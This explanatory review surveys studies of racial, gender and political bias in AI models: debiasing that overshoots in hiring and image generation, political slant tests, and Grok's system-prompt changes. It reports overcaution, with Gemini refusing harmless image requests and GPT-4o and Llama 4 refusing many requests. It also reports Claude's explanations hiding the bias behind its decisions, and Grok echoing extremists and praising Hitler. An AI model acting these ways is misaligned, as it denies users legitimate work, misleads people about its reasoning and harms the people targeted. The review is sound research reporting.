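This seems to have happened because the post-trained model read "black" as a colour. When the prompt said it was about colours, the result was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure fell to 38.5%, below chance. They also took a smaller Llama model's internal activity for the two words and copied it into a prompt asking whether a word referred to race or colour. Activity from the post-trained version pushed the answer towards colour, while activity from the base version left both meanings possible.

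Sun and colleagues suggest that a model's safety training takes effect only when the model internally represents race as relevant. To test this, they replaced the model's activity for "black" and "white" with activity recorded from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased answers from the smaller model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the model's early layers. Strengthening the representation of race reduced bias, whereas concept erasure tries to reduce bias by removing that representation.

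These results also weaken Bai's most striking example. If GPT-4 also processed "black" and "white" as colours, its perfect split may reflect the colours' associations, as in "black mood" and "white wedding", more than racial bias. But this can't explain all of the results, since Bai and colleagues also found bias, though less of it, with African and Arab names. The 71.2% score after the model had been primed with race is also still well above chance.

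### Models that reason before answering

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated Bai's word test on newer models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. It used the 15 stereotypes that showed consistent bias in the original study.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
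| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The original finding holds for all four model families when they answer immediately. Reasoning removed about two thirds of the bias in the OpenAI and Claude models and practically none in Gemini and Llama. The comparison is most reliable for Claude and Gemini, because users can switch reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI comparison used two different models, and Llama was only told to think step by step.

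Apsel and Jones then tried words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but people mostly use it about bad things, such as damage, while "restore" tends to appear with good ones. Models pick up these associations too, and reasoning did nothing to reduce them, so it apparently doesn't weaken learned associations in general. More likely, some models apply norms from post-training when they detect that a question concerns people. Apsel and Jones accept that the models might instead have become better at this test while remaining biased in other ways.

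### Which kind of removal matters

None of this post-training removed the associations by the standard of concept erasure, because a dialect, an ambiguous word or a request for a quick answer could still bring them out. It is fair to ask whether that is a failure.

A model needs some knowledge of stereotypes to do useful work, such as flagging a racist job advertisement or explaining why a joke about male nurses might offend someone. For this reason, Bai and colleagues say they don't necessarily want a model that shows no bias on their word test. But knowing stereotypes isn't enough for a model to recognize its own bias. When they asked GPT-4 to check its answers, it mostly failed to find any.

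The behavioural standard is better for judging harm because a model affects the people it assesses through its decisions. An applicant is harmed if the model marks down a cover letter for using "be" as speakers of African American English do, but not merely because the model could have completed a sentence about nurses with "she". The standard's weakness is that testers can try only some of the possible inputs. GPT-4 would have passed almost any test that mentioned race openly, and the problem appeared only when Hofmann and colleagues tested dialect.

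A company relying on this standard should test the model the way it will use it to make decisions. If real applicants write in different dialects, the test should vary dialect as well as the names on applications. If the model will compare candidates, having it rate them one at a time is not enough. A model tested with reasoning on may become more biased if the company later switches reasoning off to save money.

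Erasure makes more sense for a program with a single purpose. A tool that only shortlists nurses doesn't need information about gender, so its developer can try to remove that information and lose little of value. The developer can then check whether any gender information the linear methods missed still affects the rankings.

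## How corrections overshoot, in images and in hiring

Some corrections go so far that a model that favoured one group starts to favour the other. Researchers have reported this in image generators and in language models that assess job applicants. The arithmetic of post-training shows how easily such a reversal could happen.

### A push of the wrong size

As Resnik noted, developers reward a model for good answers but keep it close to the original. A common way to do this is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. If training finds the best possible balance, the new probability of an answer y follows this rule:

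P'(y) ∝ P(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

P(y) is the answer's original probability and r(y) is its reward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives "she" 90% and "he" 10% in a sentence about a nurse, odds of nine to one. If the reward for "he" is higher than for "she" by β × ln 9, or about 2.2β, the odds shrink by a factor of nine and the split is even. If it is higher by 4β, the odds shrink by a factor of about 55 and "she" drops to 14%. Raters only pick the answer they prefer, so they can't know how large a reward would produce an even split.

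A reward of the right size for nurses would also be wrong for most other jobs, overshooting where the original skew toward "she" was smaller and falling short where it was larger. The same advantage of β × ln 9 for "he" would lower the share of "she" from 40% to 7% in one job, but only from 95% to 68% in another.

Real training often stops before it reaches this ideal balance, and it changes weights that all the jobs share. But experiments have produced similarly uneven results. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on counter-stereotyped sentences, its stereotype score for race fell from 63.0 to 47.2, past the even split of 50, while its score for gender rose from 65.3 to 67.1. Their own method, BiasUnlearn, includes safeguards meant to prevent this.

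### Google's image generator

The best-known overshoot happened in February 2024, when Google let its Gemini chatbot create images of people. Within three weeks, according to Gizmodo (2024), many users were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google switched off images of people on Thursday, 22 February. A senior vice president published an explanation the next day.

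Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to avoid known problems with such tools. Its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said Google had not wanted it to refuse to depict any group.

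The first of these faults resembles the uniform correction in the nurse example. Variety is a reasonable default when a request leaves ethnicity open, as with a person walking a dog, but the same push towards variety makes the picture wrong when the request is for German soldiers in 1943, whose ethnicity is much less open. Raghavan didn't explain what the tuning involved, so the formula may not describe it literally. The cause is still clearer than in most such episodes, because the developer blamed its own attempt to make the images more diverse.

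### The factuality tax

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the same problem in two other image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Without correction, such models tend to draw male doctors and female nurses. A simple remedy is to add a sentence to the request asking for people of different races or genders. The researchers tested how this affected pictures of real historical groups, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States.

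The researchers assembled 756 test cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people involved in it. They used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to determine which races or genders the group had included. Two people checked a sample of 130 cases and found about 93% of the labels correct. Another program then sorted the faces in the generated images into seven racial categories and two genders.

One of the scores is the share of categories that an image correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone in the real group was white and the image shows white, Black and East Asian people, the image gets five of the seven racial categories right, or 71%. A diversity instruction lowered DALL-E 3's score from 64.9% to 56.4% for race and from 78.4% to 69.7% for gender. Stable Diffusion's scores fell by only about three points for race and one for gender.

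DALL-E 3 had shown too many racial groups even without the diversity instruction, though some of this may be due to errors by the program that classified the faces. Wan and colleagues then retrieved facts about the group's make-up from Wikipedia and added them to the request along with the diversity instruction. The racial score rose to 69.5%, higher than with no diversity instruction. The model could therefore follow the instruction fairly well when the request also included the relevant history. Both generators are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current ones behave.

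### An instruction that reversed a bias

The clearest example of overshooting in language models comes from Anthropic. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked models whether a law student should get into a course, changing only whether the student was Black or white. Their largest model, with 175 billion weights, was 3 percentage points less likely to admit the Black student than the white one. When they told it not to rely on race and had it think about how to follow that instruction before answering, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student.

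The result also depended on how much the model had been trained on human feedback, and the right amount differed between versions of the question. With the instruction alone, the model treated the two students equally after about 600 training steps, but further training made it favour the Black student. When it also reasoned about the instruction, it treated them equally after about 200 steps. Without the instruction, 1,000 steps reduced the bias against Black students but did not remove it.

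The researchers changed only the instruction, so they could be confident that it caused the reversal. They don't call the result necessarily bad, because some institutions may want to make up for past injustice where the law allows it. But the model still took race into account after being instructed to ignore it.

### Decisions that favour women and Black applicants

Later studies found that models favoured women and racial minorities even when nobody had instructed them to correct a bias. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, another group at Anthropic, gave Claude 2 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. "Yes" always helped the person. They varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 versions of these decisions.

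Claude 2 was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people of other races than to a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and the difference for Black names was not statistically significant. The direction of the effects stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the questions in a formal, emotional or sloppy style.

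The researchers largely removed the effects by adding a line to the prompt that either said discrimination was illegal or told Claude to ignore the person's demographic details. Their score measures changes in the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. The added lines cut the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%. Claude's decisions otherwise stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 0.92 between those made with and without the added lines.

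Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that such instructions can fail when the task is more like real recruitment. They varied the names on résumés from the information technology sector. With a short prompt and an instruction against bias, four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and white applicants. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction when they answered only yes or no. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

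One company was Meta, whose description of itself included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds. The researchers suspected that these phrases had caused the bias, but deleting them left it about the same size. The bias disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

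Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the applicant's race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned either, so they did not help detect the bias. Removing names would not be enough to prevent it, because models also favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

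For the open models, the researchers instead edited the models' internal activity. They found the directions in it that separated Black from white applicants and male from female applicants, then moved the activity for every applicant to the midpoint along each direction. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, and usually below 1. They had found the directions using a different set of invented decisions, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on the college affiliations. It worked much better than the instructions, but an employer who rents a commercial model usually can't edit its internals.

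### When a model has to choose

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models compare candidates directly. Each model was given a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then the same CVs with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and about 30,000 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model chose women more often than men. Stating each candidate's gender explicitly raised the share to 58.9%. When he replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced those labels between the sexes, the share fell to half.

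When the models rated the CVs one at a time, the average advantage for women was negligible and no single model's preference was statistically significant. The two CVs in a pair were about equally good, so even a slight preference could determine which one a model chose. Rozado argues this is a realistic test because employers often choose among a few similar finalists. It is less informative about earlier stages of hiring, where candidates differ more.

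The order of the CVs mattered more than gender, with the models choosing the first candidate 63.5% of the time. *Fragile preferences* found an even larger order effect in GPT-4o-mini. The model chose the woman in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, but the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8%. An employer worried about unfairness would have to correct for the order of the CVs too.

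The preference for women also appears in Japanese. For *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored them in Japanese for jobs at fictional Japanese companies. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. They also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although men hold about nine in ten management jobs in Japan. Telling the models to ignore name and gender made no significant difference.

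Hiding the names almost eliminated the gap, as expected, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. The result therefore doesn't show that hiding names would work on real applications, which may mention a women's college or a men's football team. Replacing the name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests.

### Why other studies find the opposite

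Other researchers have found that models, sometimes the same ones, disadvantage women or Black applicants. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) produced 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The difference was $899 for GPT-4o-mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter. The same model preferred women when it chose between candidates in *Fragile preferences*.

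*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found bias in both directions in a single experiment on older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with an identical résumé, but most of them offered women less pay. The researchers asked about hiring and pay separately, so the models were not lowering pay to offset their preference for hiring women. Post-training may have addressed bias in hiring, the more familiar problem, more thoroughly than bias in pay, but nobody has tested this explanation.

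A study's results also depend on how it signals an applicant's gender. In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the male versions described the applicant with words like "decisive" and the female ones with words like "empathetic". To separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, the researchers tested 300 of the résumés with four models and two recruiter roles. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Much of the pay gap therefore came from the wording of the descriptions, which most other audits keep the same for men and women.

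Results for race vary similarly. Keita and colleagues cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower. They also cite a study in which models writing hiring emails favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones. Acceptance rates in that study varied across the 820 prompt templates it used.

The wording of a job advertisement can even reverse the direction of the bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models scored non-white candidates higher than white ones when the advertisement used inclusive language, by as much as 2.03 points for Gemma 3. When it used language about cultural fit that can be a coded way of excluding people, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower. Tamkin and colleagues had also added coded phrases such as "clean-cut all-American type", but Claude 2 kept favouring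 the same groups.

Gender differences can also depend on the profession. *FAIRE* (2025) found mostly small differences in the scores that several models gave résumés. GPT-4o scored men higher in some fields and women higher in others.

These studies don't necessarily contradict one another. A model can slightly favor women when it compares two CVs and still set slightly lower salaries for them. A single number for "the gender bias of GPT-4o-mini" would hide this difference.

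### Newer models

Differences between model versions also explain some of the disagreement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested models from several years on the same résumé-screening task. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) had a gender gap of 1.9 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini (2024) had a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) had no statistically significant gap. Four models released in 2026 by different companies all had gaps below 0.7 points, compared with 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku (2024).

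The OpenAI results look like an overshoot that the company later corrected. They could also have other causes, since the three models differ in size, training text and much else. Vohra and Ravikiran audited newer models and found that names hardly mattered, which is further evidence that the problem has shrunk.

Judging by their published designs, neither audit used the company descriptions that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favoured women in the Japanese study. So it is too early to conclude that the strongest models no longer favour anyone. But results from Claude 2 or GPT-4o are weak evidence about the models employers can buy now.

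### Did debiasing cause the reversals?

Many researchers suspect that post-training overcorrects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. The paper suggests that developers may have trained models so hard to avoid harming these groups that the models now favour them. Tamkin and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for Claude 2, whose training included prompts meant to counteract racism and sexism. They also suggested that the human raters may have had different preferences from the average American voter.

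*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes two ways to test the idea. One is to check whether models favour women in typically male jobs as well as typically female ones. Rozado's results already provide much of this evidence. The models preferred women in all 70 professions, although the preference was not statistically significant for carpenters, and it tended to be stronger in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48). A uniform push in favour of women, added to the old stereotypes, would produce this pattern, because in the reward formula the push multiplies the odds by the same factor for every job and so preserves the differences between jobs. Stereotypes alone would not explain women's advantage in male-dominated jobs. But the pattern doesn't show where the push came from, and Rozado leaves open whether it was pretraining, post-training or something else.

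The other test is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that race and gender had little effect on the base models' hiring decisions. The post-trained versions were much more sensitive to both, favouring women and Black candidates. They also penalised disabled candidates. The paper calls this the first causal evidence that post-training is responsible.

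*Monocultural Biases* (2026) made a similar comparison, estimating the effects of race and gender on hiring results while holding candidates' quality constant. In the base models, the average effect of being Black was −0.003, and post-training raised it by 0.015, turning a tiny disadvantage into a small advantage. The effect of being a woman was already 0.020 in the base models, and post-training raised it by 0.011. For gender, then, post-training strengthened an existing preference rather than overshooting a correction.

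Base models are also hard to compare with chatbots, because they only continue text and may not be assessing the candidates. In *Monocultural Biases*, race, gender, age, and the candidates' quality together explained about 3% of the variation in results for one base model, Moonlight, and 6% for another, Granite 4. A model that barely responds to qualifications may barely respond to race for the same reason. Some of the increase after post-training could therefore come from the model learning to do the task at all.

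Even if post-training causes the preference, debiasing may not be the part responsible, because post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, adopt a tone and solve problems. In Gadhia and colleagues' study, even training on tasks with checkable solutions slightly raised the share of women in OLMo 3's stories. The penalty for disabled candidates is also hard to explain as an overshoot, unless developers focused their corrections on race and gender and neglected disability.

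There is therefore strong evidence that a correction caused the reversal in Gemini's images, where Google said so, and in the law-school experiment, where the researchers changed only the instruction. In hiring, a correction is a plausible explanation that fits much of the data. Researchers could test it more decisively by post-training two copies of the same base model, one with the examples meant to reduce bias and one without, and giving both the same job applications.

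## Political slant and attempts to correct it

Political answers lack the fairly clear target that a hiring tool has, which is to give two identical applications the same result whatever name is at the top. Two people can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still disagree about whether to abolish it, and they may also disagree about what a neutral answer would look like. Researchers have therefore measured political slant in several ways, and the results often conflict.

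### Questionnaires and paired requests

The oldest way to measure a model's political slant is to give it a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test asks how far someone agrees with 62 statements and turns the answers into an economic score and a social score. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) audited 26 models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that 25 of them scored in the left-libertarian quadrant on this quiz.

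Quizzes can mislead because they force a model to choose. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two quizzes to seven chatbots and repeated the question whenever one declined to answer. Most answered after one or two repeats. Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes picked an option but said the choice was arbitrary. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model would respond to an open question. Timoneda cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

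Two quizzes can also place the same model differently. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since a 2024 test, but a quiz from the Pew Research Center classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab designed to be conservative, scored as far right as Pew's scale goes. But its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions when the Brookings researchers asked each one three times.

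Paired requests test for slant without asking for the model's opinion. The tester asks for the same piece of work from opposite sides, such as an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and one supporting the Republicans', and compares the two. In Anthropic's version of this test, a model gets a low score if it defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points. However, *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that the phrases researchers insert into a template can shift the measured slant in the direction those phrases lean.

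### What users of both parties see

In a 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the anonymised answers in pairs. The participants made 180,126 judgements, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived left slant, about four times that of Google's. The second strongest was that of xAI's models, although the company's owner, Elon Musk, had promised an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

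One answer from an Alibaba model called for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, but left out victims' families and deterrence. Readers could notice the answer's slant even if nothing in it was false.

The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is the strongest part of this evidence, since Democrats had little reason to complain about answers that suited them. But perceived slant is not the same as inaccuracy, and Hall accepts that users may see a correct answer as biased and a wrong one as neutral. The study also tested a simple correction, instructing the models to take a neutral stance. Users found the resulting answers less slanted and of higher quality.

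*The Washington Post* put the same researchers' questions to newer models in June 2026. A journalist checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, the most conservative model on both of the Brookings quizzes, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

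OpenAI told the newspaper that it could not reproduce the results. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect normal use, where Claude has more room for context. The *Post* had limited answers to 30 words, which makes it harder to present two sides. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini still presented both.

### Where the slant comes from

The training text may be one cause of models' left-leaning slant. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, which conservatives often accuse of leaning left. The text is probably not the only cause, because Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that base models tended to be further right and moved left after fine-tuning.

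That finding points to the raters as a possible source of the slant. If they slightly prefer left-leaning answers, or the developers' guidelines favor such answers, the model will learn the preference. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) examined three publicly available reward models, which stand in for human raters, and found that all three gave higher scores to left-leaning statements.

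Their main experiment tested another possible cause of the slant, training for truthfulness. They trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of an open model called Pythia and four sets of facts: science, Wikipedia entries, questions designed to elicit false answers, and obvious truths a child might know. Each of the 12 models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic. On average, 11 of the 12 models scored the left-leaning statements higher, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model.

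At most about 2% of the content in the fact sets was political, and the researchers removed what they found. They also checked whether the models had merely learned a style, since false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more words like "not". A crude program that learned only short sequences of words showed the same lean as the models on the obvious facts, so style may explain that result. On the other three sets, the program's lean had no clear relationship to the models' lean.

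The truth-trained models favoured the left-leaning statement on labour unions but the right-leaning one on taxes and the death penalty. These results don't fit the idea that the truth leans left. The models also couldn't have learned from science questions whether a state should execute murderers, because that isn't a matter of fact.

Fulay and colleagues describe other limits. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side's sound more plausible. The reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. They also leave open whether training for truth produces more slant than training for something else, so the lean could have been present in Pythia from the start. The experiment shows that training data with almost no politics can still produce a model with political preferences, but not that a truthful model has to have them.

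Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) say the causes of the liberal lean are still unclear. Training text, raters and truthfulness training could all contribute, and outsiders can rarely separate their effects because companies disclose only part of how they train their models.

### The companies' own tests

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove bias from its own. OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of political bias later that year.

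OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

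OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of those political responses could be biased.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, replied that it had found bias with neutral questions too. For example, it asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown. But a one-word limit, like a quiz, rules out a balanced answer. Brookings has a better-founded complaint, which is that OpenAI provided no way to reproduce its evaluation.

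Anthropic did publish its prompts and grading instructions. Its test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%. Llama 4 came last with 66% and refused most often, in 9% of cases, so Meta apparently fell well short of its aim by this measure. Anthropic used its own model to grade its rivals, which could bias the scores, but GPT-5's verdicts matched Claude's 92% of the time, more often than human graders agreed with each other in a similar exercise. The test mainly covers US politics and grades only single replies.

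By 2026, researchers outside these companies were using harder tests. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how models wrote about counterparts such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. They separately scored sentiment consistency (whether the model uses the same tone and framing for both) and helpfulness consistency (whether it gives direct, substantive answers). A model that hedges everything scores well on sentiment consistency but badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that adopts whatever slant the user asks for does the reverse.

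| Test | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: even-handedness | GPT-5: 89% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Grok 4: 96% |
| Phan and colleagues, 2026: average of the two scores | GPT-5.5: 57.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 56.6% | Grok 4.3: 48.4% |
| *Washington Post*, 2026: most common kind of answer | Left only (80%) | Both sides (over 90%) | Left only more often than right only |

The models differ from row to row, so the table can't show whether any company improved. It does show that results depend heavily on the choice of test. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score almost the same in the second row, but OpenAI's and Google's models are at opposite extremes in the third.

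Phan and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to do better. On questions about tone, the training procedure multiplied an answer's scores for balance and usefulness, so only an answer with both received a high reward and an evasive one received almost nothing. After training on roughly 1,000 prompts, the model's sentiment score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, higher than those of any commercial model in the comparison. The final grading used a different model from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that Qwen had simply learned what one grader scores highly.

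None of these tests varies who is asking, so they would miss differences in how a model treats users with different politics. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, Timoneda had scripted users reveal their politics in small talk before raising a political question. On abortion, GPT took a position and adapted it to every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it did not adopt their views.

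### Grok's instructions

Most companies change a model's politics through training, which outsiders cannot observe. xAI, however, has repeatedly changed Grok's politics through its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. Two episodes involving Grok in 2025 had different causes, though they are often described together.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball and cartoons. xAI said "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, Gizmodo reported. The company restored the old prompt. It promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In February, xAI had likewise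 blamed an employee for an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

The change in July was deliberate. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and over the July 4 weekend xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt. They told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

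xAI did not blame the new instructions for this. It said that a software update on the night of July 7 had accidentally brought back a set of "deprecated instructions", in words that The Post Millennial quotes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI identified by experiment. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to echo extremist users instead of refusing them.

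This explanation comes only from xAI. The company temporarily rolled back the new prompt, but on July 15 it brought back one that again allowed politically incorrect claims, as The Decoder reports in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. That suggests xAI didn't regard this permission as the main cause. There were three kinds of change in these two months: an edit that xAI says nobody had approved, an instruction it wrote deliberately and later reinstated, and old lines it says it restored by mistake.

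*The New York Times* measured the prompts' effect by asking Grok 41 questions from an opinion survey under successive versions of the prompts. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The Decoder notes that a version of Grok without these prompts was more neutral. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant. The mixed results suggest that a general instruction is an imprecise way to change a model's politics.

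Later measurements mostly show Grok to the right of its competitors. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from Sweden's election campaign. Grok's positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models, compared with 0.82 for Claude and Gemini. On a scale from −2 to 2, Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged 0.83. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Grokipedia's biographies of Republican politicians were on average further to the right than Wikipedia's, while those of Democrats were in about the same position.

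The shift is not uniform, however. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. *Templated or fully synthetic?* found Grok 4.3 close to neutral on immigration. On climate change, it leaned towards urgent action only slightly less than an OpenAI model did.

### The federal purchasing rules

The US government is also trying to influence political slant through its purchasing. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers to intentionally build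 in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This is close to the FTC's later theory, which also permits steering that a company discloses.

The order is less neutral about what counts as ideology. According to Brookings, the order's definition of ideological bias includes "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Some of these are political positions, but unconscious bias is also a subject of psychological research. A truthful model would have to discuss the evidence for it.

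The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new contracts for language models to include both principles. Sellers must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. An agency may ask for more, including the results of tests with paired political prompts and a list of changes made to comply with any other government's laws, which could include a US state's anti-discrimination law. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

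Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its buyers in May. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It does not cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them.

The paperwork is easy to check, but neutrality is harder to check because the guidance doesn't require a particular test or set a passing score. From the results above, a seller of GPT-5 could cite its 89% on Anthropic's test, and a critic could cite the *Post*'s finding about a later OpenAI model. A company can also choose a test on which its model scores well. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), published by the model's maker, says that Palmyra gave both sides on 80% of the *Post*'s questions and was the most even-handed of the models compared.

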